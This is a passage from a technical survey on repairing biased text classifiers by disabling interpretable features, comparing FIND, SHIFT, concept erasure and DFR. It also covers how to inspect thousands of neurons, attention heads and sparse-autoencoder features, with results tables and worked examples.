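FPR is the false positive rate on all texts, and FPRₜ is the rate on texts that mention gender t. In the biography task, a false positive is a surgeon labelled as a nurse. If the classifier mislabels 5% of all surgeons, 15% of surgeons whose biographies contain female words and 2% of surgeons whose biographies contain male words, FPED is |0.05 − 0.15| + |0.05 − 0.02| = 0.13. FNED is the same measure for false negatives, such as nurses labelled as surgeons. A list of words like "she" and "husband" determines which gender a text mentions, so a man's biography that mentions his wife counts in both groups.

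The crowd workers were instructed not to treat gender words as evidence for either class. After seeing the results, the researchers also tried a stricter rule. One person went through the clouds again and disabled every feature whose prominent phrases contained a gender word, even if those phrases also contained useful words.

| Task and rule | Features disabled | Macro F1 | FPED | FNED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
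| Biographies, original | 0 | 0.950 | 0.250 | 0.338 |
| Biographies, crowd | 11.3 | 0.934 | 0.163 | 0.149 |
| Biographies, strict rule | 12 | 0.933 | 0.118 | 0.085 |
| Abusive tweets, original | 0 | 0.783 | 0.232 | 0.212 |
| Abusive tweets, crowd | 12 | 0.770 | 0.303 | 0.220 |
| Abusive tweets, strict rule | 18 | 0.743 | 0.205 | 0.184 |

The repair clearly worked on the biographies. The strict rule halved FPED and cut FNED by three quarters, while lowering macro F1 by less than 0.02. It disabled hardly any more features than the crowd did, so its improvement over the crowd's result came from choosing different ones.

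FIND also helped with texts from a new source. The researchers trained networks to separate Christian from atheist newsgroup posts, then tested them on web pages about religion. The crowd disabled about 14 of the 30 features. Macro F1 fell from 0.853 to 0.828 on the newsgroups but rose from 0.731 to 0.799 on the web pages. Many of the prominent words for atheism had been names of people who posted in the newsgroup, such as "Keith" and "Schneider", which don't help classify text from other sources.

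The gain was much smaller when the training data had no such obvious flaw. In a sentiment classifier for clothing reviews, the crowd disabled six features. One responded to phrases like "my 3 year old", which are common in positive reviews because parents write that their child loves the product. Macro F1 fell from 0.862 to 0.856 on clothing reviews and rose from 0.695 to 0.701 on music reviews.

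### Features that mix useful and harmful patterns

On the abusive tweets, disabling the features that the crowd workers chose raised FPED from 0.232 to 0.303, so the repaired networks treated the genders less equally than the originals. The word clouds suggest that this happened because many features responded to phrases that were both abusive and about women, such as "these girls are terrible". The crowd workers reasonably judged these features relevant to abuse, so the features stayed enabled.

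A convolutional filter adds up a score for each word, so such a feature may also respond to "girls" in a harmless tweet. If "girls" contributes 1.0 and "terrible" contributes 1.5, a harmless tweet about girls activates the feature at 1.0. With a weight of 0.5 for "abusive", that activation multiplies the odds of "abusive" by about 1.6. After the crowd has disabled 12 other features, retraining might double the weight to make up for the lost evidence, and the same activation would then multiply the odds by about 2.7. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues do not report how the weights changed, but such an increase would explain how disabling features made the bias worse.

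The strict rule disabled the mixed features, including their ability to detect abuse. This lowered macro F1 by 0.04, and the reduction in bias was not statistically significant. Neither keeping nor disabling a feature is a good choice when it contains both useful and biased patterns. The biography networks also had mixed features, such as one for "his surgical expertise", but they evidently had enough other features to detect the job words.

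### Recurrent classifiers

The mask works on an LSTM without modification because it affects only the final layer. However, Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues disabled LSTM features only to test their word clouds, and did not try to reduce a bias or improve results on new kinds of text. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo removed directions from a GRU's hidden state to find out what those directions did, and removing them lowered the GRU's accuracy. Ming and colleagues improved a GRU, but they did it by balancing its training data. None of these studies shows that disabling features made a recurrent classifier fairer or more accurate.

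Redundancy is probably the main obstacle, because the LSTM features that remain may preserve a gender bias as well as they preserve accuracy.

Zero is also a less natural value for a disabled LSTM unit than for a ReLU feature, where it means the pattern is absent. Suppose a max-pooled LSTM unit has an average activation of 0.6 and a weight of 1.0. Setting it to zero lowers the log-odds by 0.6 on an average text, whether or not the text contains the bad pattern. Setting the unit to its average avoids this shift. After retraining, the choice of value no longer matters, because any fixed value only adds a constant to each class's score, which **b** can offset.

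The biography task would make a good first test for an LSTM. One could disable every feature with gender words in either of its two clouds and check whether FPED falls by at least a third while macro F1 drops by no more than 0.02, as happened with the convolutional networks.

### SHIFT

Because mixed features are hard to repair, Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues expected FIND to work better with features that each capture one pattern. Sparse features are meant to capture one pattern each, and *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks et al., 2024) introduced a way to use them for repairs, called SHIFT ("Spurious Human-interpretable Feature Trimming").

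They chose a harder problem than FIND's. Their training set contained only male professors and female nurses, so gender predicted the label perfectly, and training on this data could not teach a classifier to rely on profession instead of gender. The test set had equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses.

The classifier was a single linear layer on top of Pythia-70M, a small language model. It received the activations from the model's second-to-last layer, averaged over the tokens of the biography. The researchers had trained SAEs on the embeddings and on the outputs of every layer and its components, and used them as follows:

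1. They estimated how much each sparse feature contributed to the classifier's accuracy on the training set, and kept the 67 features with the largest effects.
2. They read the texts that activated each feature most, and the tokens whose probability it affected most, and judged whether the feature was relevant to the task.
3. They set the 55 features they considered irrelevant to zero.
4. As an optional last step, they retrained the linear layer on the same biased training set.

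The estimate in the first step avoids running the model again for every feature. If m is the classifier's loss and zⱼ is the feature's activation, the effect of disabling the feature is approximately

$$\frac{\partial m}{\partial z_j}\,(0 - z_j)$$

For example, if the activation is 2 and the slope is −0.3, disabling the feature should raise the loss by 0.6. This estimate is usually accurate but sometimes underestimates the effect, especially in early layers.

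Marks and colleagues removed features including one that responded to female words in women's biographies and made words like "husband" and "née" more likely. They kept others, such as one that responded to "RN" and "nurse".

The table gives results in per cent on the balanced test set. Gender accuracy is how often the classifier's answer would be right if its two labels meant "male" and "female", so 50% is ideal.

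| Classifier | Profession accuracy | Gender accuracy | Accuracy on the worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
| Keywords only | 83.3 | 60.1 | 67.7 |
| 55 neurons disabled, chosen with gender labels | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 |
| 55 sparse features disabled, chosen with gender labels | 88.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
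| Trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

The first two columns also determine the classifier's accuracy on people who fit the training pattern (male professors and female nurses) and on people who don't (female professors and male nurses). If P is the profession accuracy and G the gender accuracy, both in per cent, these accuracies are P + G − 50 and P − G + 50 respectively. They are 99.3% and 24.5% for the original classifier, and 95.1% and 91.1% after SHIFT with retraining.

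The keyword baseline represents each biography by its similarity to 20 words, such as "hospital" and "tenure", and trains a linear classifier on those 20 similarity scores. Unlike SHIFT, which relies on a person to recognise irrelevant features, this baseline requires someone to list the relevant words.

Marks and colleagues could not run SHIFT on neurons because they could interpret almost none of them. In a separate test, raters gave the sparse features with the largest effects on this task an average interpretability score of 81.5 out of 100, compared with 36.0 for the corresponding neurons. Using gender labels to choose neurons did not work well either, although 55 neurons may be too few if each carries only a little of the information.

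These results come from one pair of professions and one very small model. The researchers judged the features themselves and knew that gender was the problem. Most of the 67 features responded to gendered pronouns or names, so someone who didn't know about the bias would probably have noticed it too. A rarer bad pattern might affect only one or two features and be much easier to miss.

### Automated and later versions of SHIFT

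Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, replaced the person with the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They also simplified the first step by using a single SAE at the layer that feeds the classifier. A feature's contribution is then

$$I_j = (\mathbf{d}_j \cdot \mathbf{w})\,(\bar{z}_{j,\text{pos}} - \bar{z}_{j,\text{neg}})$$

where **d**ⱼ is the feature's direction, **w** holds the classifier's weights, and the last two terms are the feature's average activations on the two classes. A feature that is equally active on nurses and professors scores zero, however strongly the classifier weighs it.

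The language model rated how closely each feature was related to gender and to profession. Its agreement with human ratings, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.44 for gender and 0.58 for profession. Even these figures may be optimistic, because the researchers adjusted the instructions after looking at disagreements in a set of 60 examples.

They measured the success of a repair by the share of the lost accuracy that it restores:

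$$S = \frac{A_{\text{repaired}} - A_{\text{biased}}}{A_{\text{balanced}} - A_{\text{biased}}}$$

In the original SHIFT experiment, the score is (88.5 − 61.9)/(93.0 − 61.9) = 0.86 without retraining. Karvonen and colleagues used the score to compare SAEs, and found that they didn't need a language model to judge the features. Instead, they trained a second linear classifier to predict gender and disabled the features that contributed most to it. This is faster, but it needs gender labels, which SHIFT was designed to avoid.

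Most later work took this shortcut. *SAEBench* (2025), a standard set of tests for SAEs, adopted it under the name "spurious correlation removal". *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) and *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) also choose features by their measured link to gender when testing new kinds of SAE. These tests evaluate SAEs, but they provide little evidence about whether a person who does not know the bad pattern could find and remove it.

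The automated scores are also much lower than 0.86. On a widely used SAE for Gemma 2 2B, Chanin measured an average of 0.174 with the top 10 features disabled and 0.351 with the top 500. In one comparison, the score for 10 features also fell during training for two of the four SAEs, so it is a poor guide to choosing an SAE for a repair. The different language model and SAE are more likely causes of the gap from 0.86 than the lack of retraining, which does not explain it. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training*, which used the test in November 2026, specifies that the test does not retrain the biased classifier after disabling the features, but the 0.86 is also for SHIFT without retraining.

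Retraining matters a great deal in larger models. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (Yin, Wei and colleagues, 2026) repeats the professor and nurse experiment on two Gemma models and introduces CircuitLasso, which fits a linear classifier with an L1 penalty to the sparse features of one layer. A person then reads the features with the largest weights and disables those related to gender. The table gives accuracies in per cent.

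| Classifier | Gemma 2 2B, profession | Gemma 2 2B, worst group | Gemma 2 9B, profession | Gemma 2 9B, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 69.6 | 4.1 | 70.8 | 23.4 |
| Keywords only | 90.1 | 86.8 | 94.7 | 91.5 |
| SHIFT | 72.8 | 43.7 | 77.1 | 67.9 |
| SHIFT with retraining | 94.2 | 92.4 | 96.0 | 90.3 |
| CircuitLasso | 77.5 | 50.5 | 81.5 | 69.8 |
| CircuitLasso with retraining | 95.1 | 92.9 | 96.9 | 91.5 |
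| Trained on balanced data | 95.1 | 91.7 | 95.7 | 90.5 |

Without retraining, SHIFT barely improved the smaller Gemma's profession accuracy, although gender accuracy fell from 79.5% to 51.6%. If gender accuracy means the same as in the original experiment, the classifier correctly labeled 43.7% of one group that breaks the training pattern and 98.7% of the other. It had almost stopped using gender but was choosing one profession far too often. Disabling the features had probably shifted every biography's score in the same direction, which retraining easily corrects. Disabling an LSTM unit can cause a similar shift if the unit's average value is not zero.

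On the smaller model, CircuitLasso took 47 seconds and SHIFT took 371. These times exclude reading the features. Reading 55 features at a minute each would take 55 minutes, so the five minutes saved matter little. The keyword baseline is a stronger alternative because, on the larger model, it did about as well as the retrained versions without anyone having to read features. However, it requires a task whose relevant vocabulary someone can list in advance, which is easy for professors and nurses but harder for sentiment or abuse.

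### Erasing a concept or correcting the data

Someone who already knows that gender is the problem can try to erase it from the activations altogether. The simplest method finds a direction **v** of length 1 that separates texts about men from texts about women, and removes each text's component along it:

$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} - (\mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{h})\,\mathbf{v}$$

Removing the direction **v** affects nearly every text, whereas disabling a sparse feature affects only the texts on which it is active. Removing **v** also discards any other information that lies along it. If the vector for "midwife" is (0.6, 0.8) and **v** is (1, 0), only (0, 0.8) is left, and the classifier loses part of its evidence for a medical job.

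Erasure requires gender labels and texts in which gender and profession vary separately. In SHIFT's training set, the texts about men are exactly the texts about professors. Any direction computed from gender labels on these texts would also separate the professions, so erasing it would remove the evidence the classifier is supposed to use.

Another option is to keep all the features and retrain the final layer on balanced data. *Deep feature reweighting* (DFR) freezes the rest of the network and uses equal numbers of texts from every combination of label and unwanted pattern, such as male and female nurses and surgeons. It therefore needs labels for the unwanted pattern and enough texts that don't fit it, unlike FIND, which also retrains only the final layer but uses the original data. If the data has no biographies of male nurses, one can create some by swapping the gender words in biographies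 of female nurses.

Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, compared DFR with LEACE, a more refined form of erasure, on BERT and RoBERTa. A language model first proposed patterns that might mislead the classifier and wrote a small program to detect each one. The researchers kept the patterns that were statistically linked to a label, then had a language model rewrite texts without them to see whether the classifier's prediction changed. The programs also supplied the groups for DFR, so nobody had to label them by hand.

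One task was to detect toxic comments, and the measure was accuracy on the worst of 16 groups (toxic and non-toxic comments about each of eight identities, such as religions). BERT's accuracy on the worst group rose from 59.0% to 65.4% with LEACE and to 71.8% with DFR. RoBERTa's rose from 55.7% to 64.6% with LEACE and to 72.1% with DFR. DFR lowered BERT's average accuracy from 92.6% to 91.0%.

Neither method worked for BERT on the other task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another. LEACE lowered ordinary accuracy by about 15 percentage points. DFR lowered it by 3.4 points and did not make the classifier more robust. Ravuru and Srivastava suggest that the bad patterns, such as counting shared words, are spread over the features for all three labels, so that changing the final layer alone cannot separate them. FIND also changes only the final layer, so it could fail on BERT for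 the same reason.

| Method | What one must know or have in advance | What it can damage |
|---|---|---|
| FIND | Readable features and people to judge them | Useful patterns that share a feature with harmful ones |
| SHIFT | SAEs for the model and a person to judge the features | The balance between classes, until retraining |
| Erasing a direction | The unwanted concept, and labelled texts in which it varies separately from the class | Any evidence that lies along the same direction, in all texts |
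| DFR | The unwanted pattern, and texts for every combination of pattern and label | Some average accuracy |

*Debiasing Without Protected Attributes* (2026) attempts to relax these requirements. For a model that predicts which answers on a question site are helpful, it uses users' descriptions of themselves, instead of labels such as gender, to find the directions to erase. This is useful when such labels are missing, but it still requires a text about each person.

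It is still uncertain whether disabling sparse features does less damage than removing directions. *SteerRM* (2026) argues that it does, based on results from reward models, which score a chatbot's answers and can favour those with elaborate formatting. It compares disabling sparse features with subtracting a fixed vector, the average difference in activations between formatted and plain answers, from every answer's activations. Just before a linear output layer, subtracting a fixed vector would change all the scores equally and leave their ranking unchanged, so the comparison is weak evidence about methods that remove each text's own component along a direction.

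DFR is the obvious method to try first when the bad pattern is known and the data contain enough exceptions to it, because it takes little compute and nobody has to interpret any features. Disabling features is more useful when the pattern is unknown or the data contain no exceptions.

### Signs of a bad repair

The most important sign is that the bad pattern returns after retraining. Suppose the male nurse's biography from the worked example also activates a third feature, which responds to "his wife", at 1.0. Its weight is only −0.2 because the classifier relied mostly on the gender feature. With the gender feature disabled, the log-odds of "nurse" are 1.0 − 0.2 = 0.8, and the probability is 0.69. But gender still predicts the label in the training data, so retraining may change the third weight to −1.2. The log-odds would then be −0.2 and the probability 0.45, so the classifier would be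 wrong again.

To detect whether retraining brings gender information back through other features, one can swap the gender words in a set of test biographies and record how much the log-odds change in the original classifier, after disabling the features, and after retraining. If the change is much larger after retraining than after disabling the features, the information has come back. This happened little, if at all, in the SHIFT experiments, where retraining moved gender accuracy from 54.0% to 52.0% on Pythia, from 51.6% to 52.4% on the smaller Gemma and from 52.8% to 51.3% on the larger one.

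A classifier may still contain information after a sparse feature representing it stops activating. Absorption is one possible reason, and Lamsiyah and colleagues point out that a model can also have several pathways for the same information. The repair should therefore be judged by the classifier's predictions, not by the activations of the disabled features.

Other signs are easier to miss if one looks only at overall accuracy:

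- One group gets much worse results than the others. The smaller Gemma's profession accuracy rose slightly after SHIFT without retraining, while more than half of one group still got the wrong label.
- One kind of error replaces another. With a method that trains a second model to absorb the bad patterns, Ravuru and Srivastava found that their patterns gave better results than simple word statistics on harmless comments about all eight identities, but worse results on toxic comments about all eight. Fewer false alarms had come at the price of more missed abuse.
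- Gender accuracy falls well below 50%. The classifier has then started to use gender in the opposite direction.
- Nothing changes. The classifier may never have used the pattern, or other features may have replaced the disabled ones at once. On film reviews, Ravuru and Srivastava found ten word patterns strongly linked to the labels, but none of the eight they could test affected BERT's predictions in the way a shortcut would. Using the patterns for DFR left accuracy practically unchanged, at 91.9% instead of 92.1%.
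- Disabling the same number of random features helps just as much. The improvement then probably comes from retraining or from a simpler classifier, not from the descriptions.
- Passing the activations through an SAE changes the labels even with no feature disabled, so reconstruction error may explain the repair's effect.
- The repair works only on the texts that people used to choose the features. A fresh test set should include texts that break the bad pattern, such as biographies of male nurses, and texts from another source.

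## Inspecting thousands of features

FIND asks ten people to judge each word cloud. If a judgement takes 30 seconds, which is an assumption, each cloud costs five minutes of human time:

| Features | Judgements | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| 30 convolutional features, one cloud each | 300 | 2.5 |
| 768 BERT features, one cloud each | 7,680 | 64 |
| 768 BERT features, two clouds each | 15,360 | 128 |
| 6,144 sparse features, one cloud each | 61,440 | 512 |

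The last row amounts to about three months of full-time work for one person. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues list this workload as a limitation of FIND, using BERT as their example.

The simplest way to save time is to have fewer people judge each feature. If each judge is right 80% of the time and the judges' errors are independent, a majority vote of nine judges is right 98% of the time, and a majority vote of three is right 90% of the time. For 768 features with one cloud each, three judges need 19 hours in total instead of the 58 that nine need, but their majority vote is wrong on about 80 features instead of 15. In practice, the errors are not independent, because an ambiguous cloud misleads several people at once.

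### Reading only the highest-ranked features

Most of the 768 features may hardly matter to the label. With two classes, one can rank them by how much each feature moves the log-odds in a typical text:

$$C_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left|\left(W_{\text{pos},i}-W_{\text{neg},i}\right)\left(f_i^{(n)}-\bar{f}_i\right)\right|$$

Here N is the number of texts, and f̄ᵢ is the feature's average activation. Subtracting the average removes any contribution that is the same for every text. The calculation takes seconds.

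The best evidence for reading only a selection of features comes from SHIFT, which removed a gender bias after one round of reading 67 sparse features. Ten judges would need less than six hours to read that many. The interactive tools rank by confusion matrix and group similar units, which also shortens the list.

Rankings by average effect can miss rare patterns. A feature that moves the log-odds by 3 in one text in 1,000 can easily reverse the label in that text, but its average effect is only 0.003. A feature that moves them by just 0.1 in every text ranks far higher, with an average effect of 0.1. Averaging only over the texts that activate a feature solves this problem but, as in SAEfarer's rankings, lets very rare features reach the top by chance. It is therefore worth ranking features both ways and leaving those with fewer than, say, 20 active texts out of the second ranking.

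In earlier layers, redundancy also distorts rankings based on disabling one feature at a time. If ten features carry the same pattern, disabling any one of them may change nothing, so all ten rank low.

### Attention heads

BERT has only 144 attention heads, so judging them would take 12 hours, compared with 64 for the final features. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues suggested disabling heads for this reason but did not try it. They cited a 2019 study of translation models by Voita, Talbot and colleagues, who used LRP to find the important heads.

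Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, measured how many heads a transformer needs. They multiplied the output of each head h by a number ξₕ, which is normally 1 and becomes 0 when the head is disabled. The importance of a head is how strongly the loss L depends on this number:

$$I_h = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left|\frac{\partial L(x)}{\partial \xi_h}\right|$$

One forward and one backward pass per text give the scores of all 144 heads. The absolute value stops opposite effects in different texts from cancelling.

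Michel and colleagues then disabled heads in steps of 10%, starting with the least important. BERT could lose 40% of its heads without a noticeable drop in accuracy when judging whether one sentence follows from another, and up to 60% when classifying film review sentences by sentiment. Beyond that, accuracy fell sharply. For sentiment, about 58 heads would be left to inspect, which would take ten judges less than five hours.

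The time saved depends on how strictly one defines an unimportant head. *Pruning for Performance* (2025) applies a similar score to a classifier for idioms and metaphors in Konkani, an Indian language. The classifier combines a multilingual BERT with a bidirectional LSTM. The paper removes only the heads that score exactly zero, which leaves 132 of the 144 and would save one hour of judging.

Pruning also has a different purpose from debugging. A head can be unimportant on average and still carry a bad pattern that affects a few texts. Most heads in these experiments were dispensable only because others could replace them. When Michel and colleagues kept only the best head in one layer and left the other layers intact, accuracy never fell by more than 0.96 percentage points. Disabling one head with a gender bias may therefore leave the bias in others.

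Some heads seem to do harm. In *Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT* (2019), disabling a head means making it attend equally to every token. On every task, disabling certain heads improved performance, and disabling a whole layer of heads could too. Searching for such heads automatically, without describing what they do, can mislead because the best of 144 trials will usually look good by chance. In one part of a translation model, Michel and colleagues found that removing a head made a statistically significant difference for only 8 of 96 heads, and half of these removals improved the translations. At the 1% significance level they used, 96 tests would produce about one significant result by chance.

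Accuracy is also the wrong guide to which features to disable when the test data have the same bias as the training data. A head that detects gender helps a classifier separate nurses from surgeons on such data, so disabling the head should lower accuracy.

### Are heads easier to describe than units?

Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, inspected all 144 heads of GPT-2 Small, a language model with the same number of layers and heads as BERT. They trained an SAE on the joined outputs of the 12 heads in each layer. The direction of each sparse feature then consists of 12 pieces, one per head. The share of feature i that belongs to head k is

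$$h_{i,k} = \frac{\lVert \mathbf{d}_{i,k}\rVert}{\sum_{j}\lVert \mathbf{d}_{i,j}\rVert}$$

where **d**ᵢ,ₖ is the piece for head k. For every head, one of the researchers read the ten features with the largest shares.

All ten features were closely related in only 14 heads. Kissane and colleagues conclude that about 90% of the heads have at least two roles. One head, for example, both copied digits from earlier in the text and helped complete web addresses. The researchers confirmed this without the SAE by showing that disabling this head hurt performance on both tasks more than disabling any other head in its layer.

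The 90% figure is only an estimate. Ten features may be too few to reveal a broad role that unites them, and the SAE may have learned some misleading features. On the other hand, some of the 14 apparently simple heads may have other roles that don't show up in their top ten features. GPT-2 Small is also not a classifier, and fine-tuning may change what heads do.

Still, inspecting heads does not seem easier. Reading ten features for each of 144 heads adds up to 1,440, nearly twice the 768 in BERT's final vector. Disabling a head with several roles would also remove the useful ones, the same problem that mixed convolutional features caused in FIND. Unlike applying FIND's mask, disabling a head would also change the input to every later layer, so people's descriptions of the final features might no longer be correct.

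### Descriptions written by a language model

A language model can read the passages in place of a person. OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023) used GPT-4 to describe all 307,200 neurons of a GPT-2 model. For each neuron, GPT-4 read passages that activated it and wrote a short description. It then used only the description to predict the neuron's activation on each token of other passages, a test known as *simulation*. The description's score reflects how well the predictions match the real activations.

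Just over 1,000 neurons, or about 0.3%, had a description that scored at least 0.8, and the vast majority of descriptions scored poorly. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tests GPT-4's most confident descriptions. Even these had high error rates, and the neurons had little or no causal effect of the kind described.

Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, made the process much cheaper and applied it to sparse features:

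1. They ran a language model and its SAE on 10 million tokens of text and recorded where each feature was active.
2. For each feature, they gave Llama 3.1 70B 40 passages of 32 tokens. The activating tokens were marked, with their strengths listed after the passage.
3. Llama wrote a short description of what the passages had in common.
4. A language model received only this description and had to separate activating passages from others.

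Paulo and colleagues compared several tests for the fourth step. The table gives each test's cost for scoring 100,000 features on 100 passages each, and the rank correlation between its scores and people's ratings of 81 descriptions.

| Test | What the model has to do | Cost with Llama 70B | Correlation with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing | Decide whether the right tokens are marked | $676 | 0.69 |
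| Detection | Decide whether the passage activates the feature | $588 | 0.59 |
| Simulation | Predict the activation on every token | $3,600 to $18,700 | 0.60 |
| Embedding | Turn descriptions and passages into vectors and compare them | about $50 | 0.32 |

Fuzzing and detection scores can differ usefully. If a feature responds to "good" only after "not", the description "the word 'good'" scores well on fuzzing, because "good" is always the marked word. It scores worse on detection, because many passages with "good" do not activate the feature.

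For 6,144 features, both tests together would cost about $78 at these prices. Writing the descriptions would add only a few dollars by either of two estimates. Paulo and colleagues estimate $200 per million features, while *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) puts their system's cost at about $1,300 for 1.5 million, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods.

Some features can be described without a language model. According to *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, the system first sets aside features that respond mainly to a position in the text and features whose strongest activations come from at most 20 different tokens. A list of words describes the second group well enough.

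### Errors in automatic descriptions

The choice of passages affects the descriptions. When Paulo and colleagues used only the passages with the highest activations, Llama wrote short, specific descriptions that often failed at lower activations. Testing the descriptions only on top passages would not reveal these failures. Passages from the full range of activations produced descriptions that covered more but were sometimes too broad. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), scores were also much lower on random text fragments than on a mixture that included the top ones, although the sparse features still did better than the alternatives.

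Rare features may not activate in enough passages. In an SAE with 131,000 features, 15% never activated in 10 million tokens, and another 15% activated at most 200 times. Classifier datasets are often smaller. AG News, for example, has under 5 million words, so the rarest features might have only a handful of examples.

Using a better model to write feature descriptions may help less than one would expect. Paulo and colleagues found that descriptions by Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored hardly better than Llama's, and that both scored similarly to a person's. Much stronger models have since replaced both, but even a perfect model cannot give a short, accurate description of a feature that responds to five unrelated things.

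A good score also does not show that a feature reflects anything the model learned, because Heap and colleagues found similar scores in trained and random transformers. The gap between trained and random was wider in the smallest model they tested, with 70 million parameters, than in the largest, with 6.9 billion. BERT is much closer in size to the smallest, so the scores may be somewhat more informative for a BERT classifier, but relying on this would require comparing the classifier with a random version of itself.

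Some features are easier to describe by their effect than by their input. Paulo and colleagues found one that made a model write words connected with reputation, although the passages that activated it had no simple pattern. On average, features with low fuzzing scores had slightly better descriptions of their effects. Describing effects helps only a little in a classifier, because the output is one of a few labels and hundreds of features may support the same one.

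### Neuron to Graph

Foote, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Neuron to Graph*, replaced the written description with a structure that a program can search. Their method starts from passages that strongly activate a neuron and treats each passage as follows:

1. It finds the token with the highest activation and keeps only as much of the preceding text as the neuron needs to reach half that activation.
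2. It replaces each remaining token with a blank to find out which ones matter.
3. It replaces the important tokens with likely alternatives, which a small relative of BERT suggests, and keeps the new texts if they still produce at least half the activation.
4. It merges all the resulting sequences into a graph that leads from the context words to the activating word.

The graph can predict activations on new text, so it can be tested without a second language model. Foote and colleagues built graphs for all 18,432 neurons of a six-layer language model in about 48 hours on one inexpensive GPU, or roughly nine seconds per neuron. At that speed, 768 features would take about two hours.

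The graphs described early layers much better than late ones. Their average F1 score for predicting strong activations fell from 0.68 in the first layer to 0.37 in the last. A list of activating words without context scored 0.53 and 0.27 in the same layers. Foote and colleagues explain that later neurons respond to more abstract patterns with many possible wordings, while the graphs match exact tokens. A classifier's final features come from the last layer, where the method is weakest. The model used softmax linear units, which should make its neurons easier to describe than BERT's, and the test passages all came from each neuron's top 20.

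The graphs help with debugging because one can search them for every neuron that involves "she" and compare them automatically. Foote and colleagues found 60 pairs of neurons whose graphs overlapped by more than 90%, including an identical pair in the second and fifth layers. Disabling only one neuron in such a pair would probably leave the pattern in place. The graphs also make some polysemantic neurons obvious. One neuron's graph had three unconnected parts, one each for a Dutch, an English and a Swedish phrase.

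The method should suit a forward LSTM because the method looks for context only before the activating word. It would keep "not" and "good" together, while word clouds separate them. Units with activations that can be negative would need a second graph for their lowest values, and BERT would need a version that also looks at the words after the activating word.

### Training for fewer features

One can also build a classifier that has fewer features to describe. Inserting a layer of 30 ReLU units between BERT's final vector and W would reduce the judging to 2.5 hours. But the 30 units would have to share all the patterns that 768 entries carried before, which could make them harder to describe. Among the language models that Korznikov and colleagues trained, the smallest dense model has only 1,280 neurons, and their descriptions were barely better than guessing. The sparse model's descriptions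 were much better, but it has 40,960 neurons, which would take ten judges about 3,400 hours, compared with about 107 for the small model.

ClassifSAE finds 20 concepts in an existing classifier, few enough for ten people to judge in less than two hours. But replacing the classifier's activations with the rebuilt ones changed the label of 2 to 4% of texts, and a rare bad pattern could easily explain some of these changes.

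A simpler option is to retrain only the final layer with an L1 penalty, as in the work on the sentiment neuron. The penalty stops many features from affecting the label, whereas a ranking leaves the unread features in use. When several features carry the same pattern, the penalty tends to keep one or two, and which ones it keeps may change with the data. People would therefore have to read the remaining features again after each retraining.

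### The largest feature sets

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three SAEs on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial language model from Anthropic. They counted a feature as dead if it never activated in 10 million tokens.

| Features in the SAE | Dead | Features left |
|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | 1.0 million |
| 4,194,304 | 35% | 2.7 million |
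| 33,554,432 | 65% | 11.7 million |

Having ten people judge each of the 11.7 million features would take almost a million hours of work, or nearly 500 years for one person working full time. Templeton and colleagues instead read random samples of 50 features and 50 neurons, and had Claude 3 Opus describe and test 100 of each. The sparse features did clearly better than the neurons in both comparisons. The researchers also explored selected features and their neighbours (features with similar directions). They state that exploring features at this scale is an open problem.

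They found that the rarer a concept was, the more features an SAE needed before one represented it, which suggests that large dictionaries may be unavoidable for rare patterns. They also found it easier to check whether a feature's active passages fit its description than whether the feature activates on every text that fits. Someone debugging a classifier needs the second check too, because if a feature for "she" misses half the occurrences of the word, other features are also involved.

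Later work has mostly made descriptions cheaper and more widely available. Paulo and colleagues published descriptions for several SAEs with 16,000 to 262,000 features, so users of those models can search them. In their November 2026 survey, Barez and colleagues still list scalability as an open problem.

### Has scale made classifiers easier to debug?

Computation is no longer an obstacle. Training an SAE on a BERT classifier takes minutes, and using a language model to describe and test the SAE's features costs less than $100.

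People can read hardly more features than before. In the studies that led to a repair or a discovery, someone still read a few dozen features, but researchers now have better ways of choosing them. Dugan and colleagues come closest to showing that automatic descriptions help with a text classifier, since the descriptions showed that their detector relied on formatting. But they built this detector from sparse features rather than repairing an existing one. Templeton and colleagues did not study a text classifier, and none of these projects compared debugging with and without automatic descriptions.

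The accuracy of the descriptions is now the main limit, because even low error rates produce many errors among thousands of features. Suppose 20 of 6,144 sparse features respond to gender, and a search of the descriptions finds 90% of them but also wrongly selects 1% of the others. The search returns 18 correct features and about 61 wrong ones, and misses two gender features. Ten people can check these 79 features in under seven hours, instead of the 512 hours needed for all 6,144. Swapping the gender words in a few hundred texts and recording which features change should reveal the two missing features, since this test does not use the descriptions.

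Such a search only works for a pattern that someone already suspects. To find an unexpected pattern, a person still has to read down a ranked list and recognise what does not belong.
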